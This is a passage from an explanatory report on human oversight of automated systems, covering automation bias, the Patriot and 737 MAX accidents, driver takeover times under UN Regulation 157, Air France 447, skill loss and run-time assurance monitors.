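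The radar was weak evidence at first, because it could detect missiles only well after launch and would have shown nothing whether or not the attack was real. The number of missiles was stronger evidence. It came from the suspect system, but Petrov could compare it with what he knew about American strategy, which was not part of the computer's analysis.

Even so, he put the odds at 50/50, so the choice depended on which mistake would be worse. Reporting an attack that wasn't happening might have led Soviet leaders to launch a real one. Dismissing a real attack would have lost them some warning time, but ground radar would have picked up the missiles minutes later, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes. That mistake could have been terrible too, but there was a chance to correct it.

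Petrov gave these reasons in interviews years later. One correct decision made at even odds does not show that his judgement was reliable, and another officer with the same evidence could reasonably have passed the warning on.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports or recommends and to discount evidence against it. It overlaps with complacency, or failure to check, but can also affect an operator who is looking straight at the evidence. Psychologists distinguish between errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine.

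Horowitz and colleagues cite flight-simulation experiments in which participants with a very good but imperfect aid tended to miss problems it did not point out, and to follow it even when their training suggested the aircraft might be at risk. In another simulator study, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted they would only have reduced the engine to idle.

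A second crew member does not necessarily reduce automation bias. In one study, crews of two pilots showed as much of it as pilots flying alone. In another, people showed less of it when they were accountable for the accuracy of their decisions.

Accepting a wrong recommendation does not by itself prove bias. With the machine that fails once in 10,000 cases, a person who always agrees with it does better than the eager operator in the table. To prove bias, an investigator must show that the operator had, or could easily have obtained, evidence against the recommendation and gave it too little weight. Two American air-defence accidents show how difficult this can be.

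### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. Their other nine engagements in the war were against real ballistic missiles.

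#### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at night and had just begun to descend when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery's crew. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) traces the accident to a series of failures. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered weapons worldwide, so they were much broader than the Iraqi threat required, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified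 the aircraft as its path changed.

The battery's crew checked by sending an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that its own crew didn't know about. The battery also couldn't identify the aircraft with a second, unencrypted form of the signal, because it hadn't loaded the codes.

The check was also less independent than it looked. The computer had already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying the aircraft as hostile, so the crew were counting the same evidence twice. A view of the wider airspace would have given the crew independent evidence, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery.

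FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, adds that the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had engaged a real ballistic missile the day before. That success would have given them good reason to trust the next classification. Holding fire could also have killed them if the missile had been real.

#### The F-18

After the first accident, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. They left the system in automatic mode but had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made the launchers ready. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that radar interference then created a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries told them to bring their launchers to ready.

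He meant only to get the launchers ready, but he either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. A missile took off, searched for the non-existent target with its own seeker and found the F-18.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and relied on hindsight, since the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

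#### How far automation bias explains the accidents

Horowitz and colleagues contrast Petrov, who resisted automation bias, with the Patriot operators, who they believe succumbed to it. There is good evidence that the Army encouraged too much trust. It had a culture of trusting Patriot without question, and the general who requested a review of the accidents complained of "unwarranted trust in automation", as Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about using the automatic mode.

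But the label describes the accidents less well than this contrast suggests. Petrov could compare the warning with his briefings and with ground radar. The crew that shot down the Tornado had very little evidence that contradicted the computer, and even the most sceptical crew might have fired. Horowitz and colleagues write that people had the final decision to fire in both accidents. On Hawley's account, the officer in the second accident did not realise that he was making that decision, so confusion about the system's mode explains his order better than excessive trust does.

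The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission, Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war. In the inequality, the Air Force had reduced wrongful shots by raising f close to 1 for missile defence. This did little harm only because no more ballistic missiles came.

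The Army later increased oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests when operators faced situations they had not practised.

### Experiments on people and AI together

Accidents cannot show how often people improve on a machine's decisions, because nobody counts the cases that went well. Experiments can compare people alone, the machine alone and the two together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

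People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger for decisions between fixed options (g = −0.27). Creative tasks had a small gain (g = 0.19), which could have been due to chance.

The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the second figure comes close to directly measuring the effect of people overruling a better machine.

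Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks in which the AI was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. That was four percentage points below the AI alone, so they must have rejected at least 5% of its correct answers. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. That was 17 points above the AI alone, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

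These experiments resemble approving a recommendation more than supervising a car or aircraft. The AI in the examples was wrong in 27% of cases, so participants met errors often. An accuracy score also counts both kinds of mistake equally, as if L and C were the same. An operator who lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if the failures they catch are far worse than the ones they cause.

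#### Newer evidence

The pattern also holds for newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the earlier review, so it does not show that combinations have become worse. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which is few for a review of this size.

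Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This fits the inequality, since a person who decides only the cases they are good at has fewer chances to overrule the AI when it is right. But the studies differed in many other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement.

A more optimistic reading of the 2024 review is that most participants had no chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the review's 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only ten included conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

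When the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback, people and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the confidence interval included zero. Only 24 comparisons had both, and none of the experiments varied feedback directly, so this is more a promising hypothesis than a correction of the earlier result.

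It may also be hard to apply outside the laboratory, because an operator who overrules a machine often never finds out what it would have done. A driver who brakes because the car seems not to have detected a cyclist does not learn whether the car would have braked by itself. Berger and colleagues note that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning, so simulators that replay the case without the override may be one of the few ways to give operators this feedback.

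### Failing to step in when the breakdown is plain

Operators may also see that the machine is failing and still do nothing. *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (Kawai, Lala and colleagues, 2024) tested an animated character that listens to people talk about their day and gives short, sympathetic replies. A remote operator could listen in and speak through the character. In pilot tests, the researchers told operators to take over whenever they felt the conversation was breaking down. Nearly half never did, even during long silences, and users rated the system no better than one without an operator.

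Kawai and colleagues suggest that the operators were unfamiliar with the system, felt it was rude to interrupt or could not tell when to step in, but they did not test these explanations. The stakes were also very low, whereas a driver facing a collision would not worry about being rude. In Zhang and colleagues' driving simulator, people short of time erred towards avoiding a collision. Reluctance is probably worse where stepping in is unfamiliar or socially awkward, as it might be for a junior employee stopping a process that everyone else seems happy with.

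If half of a company's operators are so reluctant that they never intervene, h is halved, but so is f, because these operators make no needless overrides either. The break-even point in the inequality therefore stays the same, but the company gets less protection. With the machine that fails once in 1,000 cases, the eager operators would save 300 L per million cases instead of 600 L.

In a later version, the system prompted the operator to take over, for example when the user had been silent for more than four seconds or the character had given three stock replies in a row. Users rated this version as more empathetic and more interested than the fully automatic one, though not significantly more natural or satisfying. Each group had only 20 users, and the study did not directly compare prompted and unprompted operators.

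In this experiment, operators could step in only when the system prompted them, so they no longer served as an independent check on it. A prompt can overcome an operator's hesitation about a breakdown the machine has detected, but it doesn't help when the machine misses a failure.

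## Taking control in time

An operator who has decided to step in still needs time to do it. Takeover time runs from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the operator's first effective control action. The time budget runs from the takeover request to the moment when the harm can no longer be prevented. Most measurements of both come from cars, where a driver who was just reading may have to steer at motorway speed.

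### From the request to stable control

Imagine a Level 3 car on a motorway whose driver is reading a phone. The lane markings disappear at some roadworks, and the car asks the driver to take over. The driver then has to:

1. Perceive the alert. A sound or vibration reaches someone who is looking elsewhere, while a light on the dashboard may not.
2. Look up, and put the phone down.
3. Regain the picture, which means finding out where the lanes go, which vehicles are nearby and how fast they are moving.
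4. Choose whether to brake, steer or simply stay in the lane.
5. Act on that choice.
6. Stabilise the car, so that it holds its lane at a sensible speed.

These steps overlap, and the hands can reach the wheel before the driver understands the situation. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) report that the time drivers need to get ready at the controls hardly varies between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Drivers grab the wheel with the same movement on an empty road as in heavy traffic, but they take longer to understand heavy traffic because they have to check the mirrors and judge the speed of several vehicles.

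A sensor that detects hands on the wheel therefore shows only that the driver is ready to move. Liang and colleagues instead treat the takeover as ending at the first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. This test is still rough, because a startled driver can jerk the wheel past 2 degrees without having looked in a mirror.

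### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 experiments, involving 4,556 participants, to find out what makes takeovers fast or slow. The experiments produced 520 mean takeover times, which averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The range is wide because the tasks differed. In one experiment, participants had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest, the car counted down from 60 seconds, and participants took over after about 20 seconds.

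Some experiments compared two conditions while keeping everything else the same. The table gives the average differences.

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
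| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of none | +0.49 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual request only | −1.41 s |

The last three rows are each based on five or fewer experiments. The effect of traffic is especially uncertain because *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, a separate meta-analysis of 51 studies, links heavier traffic to shorter takeover times. Traffic gives drivers more to check, but it can also make the situation more urgent.

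Drivers holding a device take over more slowly, partly because they have to move their arms back to the controls, which can take longer than perceiving and processing the alert. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a statistical model of an urgent takeover that adjusted for other differences between experiments, holding a device added only about 0.6 seconds.

Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. They are no less able to respond, but if nothing forces them to hurry, they check the mirrors or adjust their seating position first. Drivers' choices may also explain why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers react more slowly, but may choose to take over sooner out of caution.

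A short takeover time can therefore be a bad sign. In several of the experiments, drivers under time pressure or heavy mental load took over quickly but braked or steered violently. Liang and colleagues report that longer time budgets lead to steadier control and fewer crashes, up to a point. But evidence on crashes is limited. Only eight of the 36 simulator studies reviewed in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reported a crash rate.

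### The limits of simulator evidence

Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. A simulated crash can't injure participants, so they may respond less urgently than they would on a road. Other features of the experiments probably make them respond faster. Participants often know the experiment is about takeovers, and in 92 of the experiments the same people took part in more than one condition. Participants are about one second slower at their first takeover than at their second, and a driver whose car has had no trouble for six months is more like a participant at the first.

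The published mean response times also exclude participants who never responded, although these are the people designers most need to know about. Few experiments include drivers who are drunk or have fallen asleep.

Liang and colleagues calculate an average time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars that four manufacturers reported, less than half the average in the mostly simulated experiments. But the people at the wheel were probably trained test drivers who were watching the road, so little can be inferred from their speed about how quickly a commuter reading a phone would respond.

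Soares and colleagues found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in simple experiments that used basic simulators and gave participants no other task. These features occurred together, so the analysis cannot show which one mattered. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of simulator quality itself. Simulators are more reliable for comparisons, such as whether a phone slows drivers down, than for measuring exactly how many seconds a takeover takes. Zhang and colleagues warn that their averages cannot establish how large a time budget is safe.

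### How much time to allow

Researchers usually measure the time budget up to the collision or the point where the system reaches its limit, and they often give distracted drivers 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues doubt that this is enough. In one experiment, drivers given 7 seconds understood the situation poorly, and researchers in another concluded that 7 seconds may not meet most drivers' needs in real takeovers.

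One paper lists 11 experiments whose recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. In its calculations from ten of these, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take control, which left another 6 seconds in the recommended budget. This extra time, which the paper calls a takeover buffer, allows for slow drivers and gives everyone time to finish the manoeuvre.

The 6-second average is a weak basis for a standard, because researchers in eight of the 11 experiments recommended the longest time budget they had tested, or an even longer one. If they had also tested 12 seconds, the average might have been longer.

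Giving drivers more time to take over eventually stops helping. In one experiment, time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds produced mean takeover times of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, so drivers given 15 seconds took no longer on average than those given 11. A driver who gets a request very early may also see no reason for it and ignore it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that outcomes first improve as the budget grows, then slowly decline. They have not measured this curve, and the best budget probably depends on the person, since older drivers in one experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15.

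One proposed solution is an adaptive time budget. The car would predict how long the driver will need to take over, using signs such as where the driver is looking and how complex the traffic is, and add a buffer. This could work well before a motorway exit, where the handover is expected in advance. It helps less with an unexpected obstacle, because the range of the sensors limits how much notice the car can give. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car must detect the problem 300 metres away to give 10 seconds' notice. If its sensors can't reach that far, it has to drive more slowly to give the same notice.

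### Why the mean is the wrong design figure

Within an experiment, most drivers take over fairly quickly and a few take much longer. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has this shape. Suppose takeover times are lognormal with a median of 2.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. The mean is then 2.83 seconds, or 1.13 times the median. Zhang and colleagues found a ratio of 1.12 in 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, so the assumed spread is reasonable.

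The share of drivers who have not acted after t seconds is

P(T > t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/2.5)/0.5),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For 5 seconds, ln(2)/0.5 is about 1.39, and about 8% of the curve lies above that value.

| Time since the request | Drivers who have not yet acted | Distance covered at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s (median) | 50% | 75 m |
| 2.83 s (mean) | 40% | 85 m |
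| 5 s | 8% | 150 m |
| 7 s | 2% | 210 m |
| 10 s | 0.3% | 300 m |

If a designer allowed only the mean time drivers need to take control, two drivers in five would not have control when the time ran out. Even with 10 seconds, about 2,800 drivers in a million would not have acted.

The mean is also a poor guide to how many drivers are this slow. If the log standard deviation were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the mean would rise by only 6%, to 2.99 seconds, but the share of drivers taking more than 10 seconds would rise from 0.3% to 1%. If handheld phones added 1.33 seconds to the mean and the log standard deviation stayed at 0.5, 27% of drivers would take more than 5 seconds and about 2.3% would take more than 10 seconds.

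A driver who acts before a collision may still be too late to prevent it. Suppose a stopped lorry is 150 metres ahead, and the car continues at 30 metres per second until the driver brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 75 metres, so the driver must brake within 2.5 seconds, even though the collision is 5 seconds away. Although 92% of drivers would touch the controls before the impact, only half would stop in time. With 300 metres of warning, the driver would have 7.5 seconds to brake, and about 1.4% would still be too late.

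### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

A system that has to work for almost everyone therefore needs a safe response to a driver who does nothing. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires such a response from automated lane keeping systems, the kind of Level 3 system carmakers have sold in Europe. The regulation covers roads without pedestrians or cyclists where a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

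The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. The car must show it visually and add a sound or a signal the driver can feel. Within 4 seconds, the warning must become stronger and, if the car is moving, include a signal the driver can feel. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving and may slow down. If the driver has not taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began. It brakes to a standstill with its hazard lights on, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

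For events known in advance, such as the car's exit from the motorway, the demand to take over must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At a constant 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres during the 10 seconds the driver has to respond, then needs about 163 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s². The demand would therefore have to come at least about 520 metres before the exit.

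The driver does not always get 10 seconds before a hazard. When something unexpected happens, the car has to demand a takeover as soon as it detects the problem, however close it is. After a severe failure, it may start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately. If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car itself to brake as hard as necessary, even while it is asking the driver to take over. This follows Bainbridge's advice that responses to failures that unfold within seconds should be automatic.

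The rules also address drivers who take the wheel before they understand the situation. During a transition demand, if a driver takes hold of the wheel, the car must confirm that they are attentive before the system switches off, for example by checking that they are looking mainly at the road. However, a driver who holds the wheel and steers or brakes hard enough can take control without this check, so a startled driver could still take over before understanding the situation.

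When the car demands that the driver take over, it must stop films and other entertainment on its own screens. But it can't switch off a handheld phone, and handheld devices slow drivers' responses the most.

In the lognormal example, the 0.3% of drivers who don't respond within 10 seconds would be in a stopped car instead of a crash. A system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre to reach a safer place. If conditions prevent this, it stops in its own lane, and drivers behind it may then face the same hazard the BlueCruise drivers failed to see.

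### Which Level 3 cars are on sale

Mercedes-Benz introduced its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in the S-Class and EQS in 2022, and BMW added Personal Pilot L3 to the 7 Series in March 2024. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, no other models offered Level 3 when BMW decided to withdraw its system. Mercedes removed Drive Pilot from the revised S-Class in late January 2026, according to Huang's *BMW retreats from L3 autonomy, betting instead on a smarter L2*. BMW left its system out of the revised 7 Series that spring, and S&P Global (2026) expected the EQS to lose Drive Pilot that year too. German buyers therefore probably can't order a new Level 3 car at the end of 2026, though the ones already sold remain on the road.

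Both companies had sold a system that drivers could seldom use. BMW's cost about €6,000 and worked only on motorways with separated carriageways, at up to 60 km/h. According to BMWBlog, it did not work in roadworks, in rain or below 3°C. Mercedes had raised its system's speed limit to 95 km/h in Germany, but S&P Global reports that conditions and geography still restricted its use. BMW's head of development said in March 2026 that there was too little demand to make Level 3 profitable.

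These reasons are commercial, and none of these reports blames drivers who failed to take over, but the commercial and safety problems are connected. At 60 km/h, a car covers 167 metres during the 10-second period, less than half as far as at 130 km/h. Limiting the system to low speeds and good weather makes it easier for the car to cope until the driver is ready, but it also excludes most journeys on which a driver would want to read.

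Other companies still plan to sell Level 3 cars. Volkswagen has begun testing in Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors will introduce a system that lets drivers look away from the road on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Mercedes is bringing hands-free motorway driving at up to 85 mph to the United States (DeMattia, *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*). DeMattia compares the feature to GM's Super Cruise, a Level 2 system, and the 10-second rule does not cover Level 2.

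### Air France 447

Having plenty of time does not help an operator who misunderstands the situation. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, at night over the Atlantic. The captain was on a rest break, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, which gave the computers inconsistent readings and caused the autopilot to disconnect.

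One of the co-pilots announced within about a second that he had the controls. This was an excellent response as measured by takeover time. The aircraft was flying normally, and the correct procedure was to hold its pitch and engine thrust at known safe values until the airspeed readings returned about a minute later.

Instead, he pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but he mostly kept pulling back. The aircraft fell into the ocean about four minutes and 20 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

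The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its final report (2012) that the crew never understood they had stalled. The cockpit warnings made the stall harder to recognize. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but later stopped when the measured airspeed fell so low that the computers rejected the data. When the pilot eased the nose down, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action seemed to cause the alarm. The fault had also switched off the protection that normally prevents an A330 from stalling, however hard the pilot pulls back on the stick.

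The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection. By then the aircraft was falling with its nose high, and he had missed what caused it. He did not identify the stall either.

Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and flown on safely, so the design did not make the accident inevitable. But the BEA found that neither co-pilot had received high-altitude training in handling unreliable airspeed readings or flying by hand. They had several minutes to regain control, but they had to diagnose a rare fault while flying by hand, which they had hardly practised at that altitude.

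### The loss of manual skill

The accident fits Bainbridge's argument about lost practice, but a single crash cannot show how much skill pilots lose. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did.

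For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

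The two results are compatible. A pilot can become less precise and still fly acceptably, while losing more of the thinking skills that manual flight requires. For a human fallback, the loss of thinking skills is probably worse, and it more closely resembles the failure on Air France 447. An occasional landing by hand is therefore not enough practice, so pilots also need to work through failures without help from the automation.

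Skill may also fade quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI aid. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in the bowel in 28.4% of patients in the three months before, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

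Airlines regularly test their pilots in simulators and can add practice where it is lacking. The owner of a self-driving car usually takes no such test and may discover a loss of skill only when they have to take control.

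## Who has the last word when operator and machine disagree

An operator can notice a failure, judge it correctly and act in time, yet change nothing because the machine overrides the command. Designers therefore have to decide in advance whose command takes effect when the two conflict. In most cars, the driver can override cruise control by pressing the brake. A lift, however, keeps its doors closed between floors whatever button a passenger presses. In other systems, authority depends on the situation. An airline pilot normally follows the air traffic controller, but has to follow a collision-avoidance computer's instruction to climb or descend even if it contradicts the controller's.

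Suppose an operator and a machine each judge whether an aircraft is about to stall. The machine is right 99% of the time and the operator 90%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they disagree about 108 times, and the machine is right in 99 of those disagreements, so it should have the last word. Now suppose a sensor fault cuts the machine's accuracy to 50%. They disagree in about 500 of 1,000 cases, and the operator is right in 450 of them, so a rule that always favours the machine would give the wrong answer in 90% of disagreements.

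Shifting authority between operator and machine as the situation changes requires someone or something to detect the change. A machine that could always detect its own sensor failures would not be wrong half the time. The more accurate judge is not always the one to follow, because the harm from each kind of mistake also matters, as in the override inequality.

### Letting the human overrule

The main argument for giving people the last word is that they can deal with situations the designers did not foresee. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA paper on electric aircraft by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, cites research on major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. The figures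 come only from incidents that pilots handled well, so they don't show how often pilots make a malfunction worse.

*Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of United Airlines Flight 232, which lost all its hydraulics in 1989. The pilots could steer only by varying engine thrust, and more than half of the people on board survived the crash landing. A computer that blocked unusual thrust settings could have prevented the pilots from steering.

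Alves and colleagues would let a pilot override both the automation and its safety alarms, and register "disagreement" for engineers to analyse later, a record that would also capture needless overrides. They also point out that conventional automation disconnects when it meets conditions it cannot handle, and leaves the crew to fly the aircraft. If a single pilot is busy fighting a cockpit fire, the automation has to keep flying even though the pilot has the last word, and even in conditions for which nobody could certify it as safe.

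### The Boeing 737 MAX

In principle, the pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had the last word. The aircraft's engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots could counter MCAS with switches on the control column, or cut the power to the stabiliser's motor.

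Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would take "immediate and appropriate" corrective action if MCAS activated by mistake (Shepardson, 2019). In practice, this meant responding within about four seconds, an assumption that US certification guidance allowed. A US House committee that investigated the aircraft found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

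#### What the crews faced

MCAS took its readings from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure how steeply the wings meet the air. On Lion Air Flight 610, on 29 October 2018, that sensor was faulty. As the aircraft took off, the control column began to shake, the usual warning of a stall, and other warnings showed mismatches in the airspeed and altitude readings. When the flaps came up, MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain trimmed it back up, but about five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS pushed it down again.

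On Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018, a faulty sensor caused the automated flight-control system, MCAS, to push the aircraft's nose down more than 20 times, and the captain countered each push. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, so the crew had to work out what was moving the stabiliser while they dealt with other warnings. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to cancel each push, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely, with the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit.

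Before Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, Boeing had told airlines how to respond if MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic trim software, wrongly pushed the nose down. When this happened, the crew cut power to the stabiliser motor as instructed, but they were flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept them from turning the stabiliser back with the hand wheel. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off. This accident and the crash of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 killed 346 people.

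The chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would", according to Flight Safety Foundation. The FAA is the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) dealt with certification, and the board did not analyse whether the pilots made mistakes. In a letter to the FAA, it criticised the regulator's guidance on how pilots respond to failures. An engineer who tests one fault at a time, with a pilot who expects it, will measure a faster response than a crew can give with several alarms sounding.

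#### The redesign

Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors. Under the plan Shepardson reports, MCAS cannot operate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and it can activate only once unless the problem has completely cleared. The version the FAA approved in November 2020 also never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling back on the column. The FAA required simulator training too.

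Comparing the sensors makes a false activation less likely, so crews should seldom need to overrule MCAS. The other limits address what went wrong in the two cockpits. The pilots had the authority to overrule the software, but it activated again each time, so they had to keep overruling it under growing physical load.

### Run-time assurance

The opposite arrangement lets a machine block commands that would lead to harm. The general method is run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor that engineers have verified stands between a controller and the machine it controls. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe how it works:

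1. The primary controller issues a command. It may be a neural network, ordinary software or a person.
2. The monitor checks whether the command would keep the machine inside the safe set, meaning the states from which it can still avoid harm.
3. If so, the command passes through unchanged.
4. If not, a backup controller takes over and performs a simple manoeuvre. A car might brake to a stop, while an aeroplane, which can't stop, might fly in a circle.
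5. Once the danger is over, the system switches back to the primary controller.

The safe set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Take a car heading for a wall at speed v, with brakes that can slow it at a rate a and take a time τ to respond. It can stop in time only if its distance d from the wall satisfies

d ≥ v·τ + v²/(2a).

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with braking of 6 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.2 seconds, needs about 37 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from an obstacle, no command can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to act at 37 metres or earlier, when a driver may still see no emergency. If engineers add a wide margin for error, the monitor will interrupt drivers who were about to brake anyway.

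Returning control to the primary controller also needs care. If it regains control as soon as the car re-enters the safe set, it may drive straight back out, and control will switch back and forth between it and the backup. One solution is to keep the backup in charge until the car meets a separate condition, such as coming to rest, or until a person has checked it. Another is to replace the abrupt switch with a filter that picks the safe command closest to the one the primary controller gave. Hobbs and colleagues note that this makes the control smoother but takes more computation.

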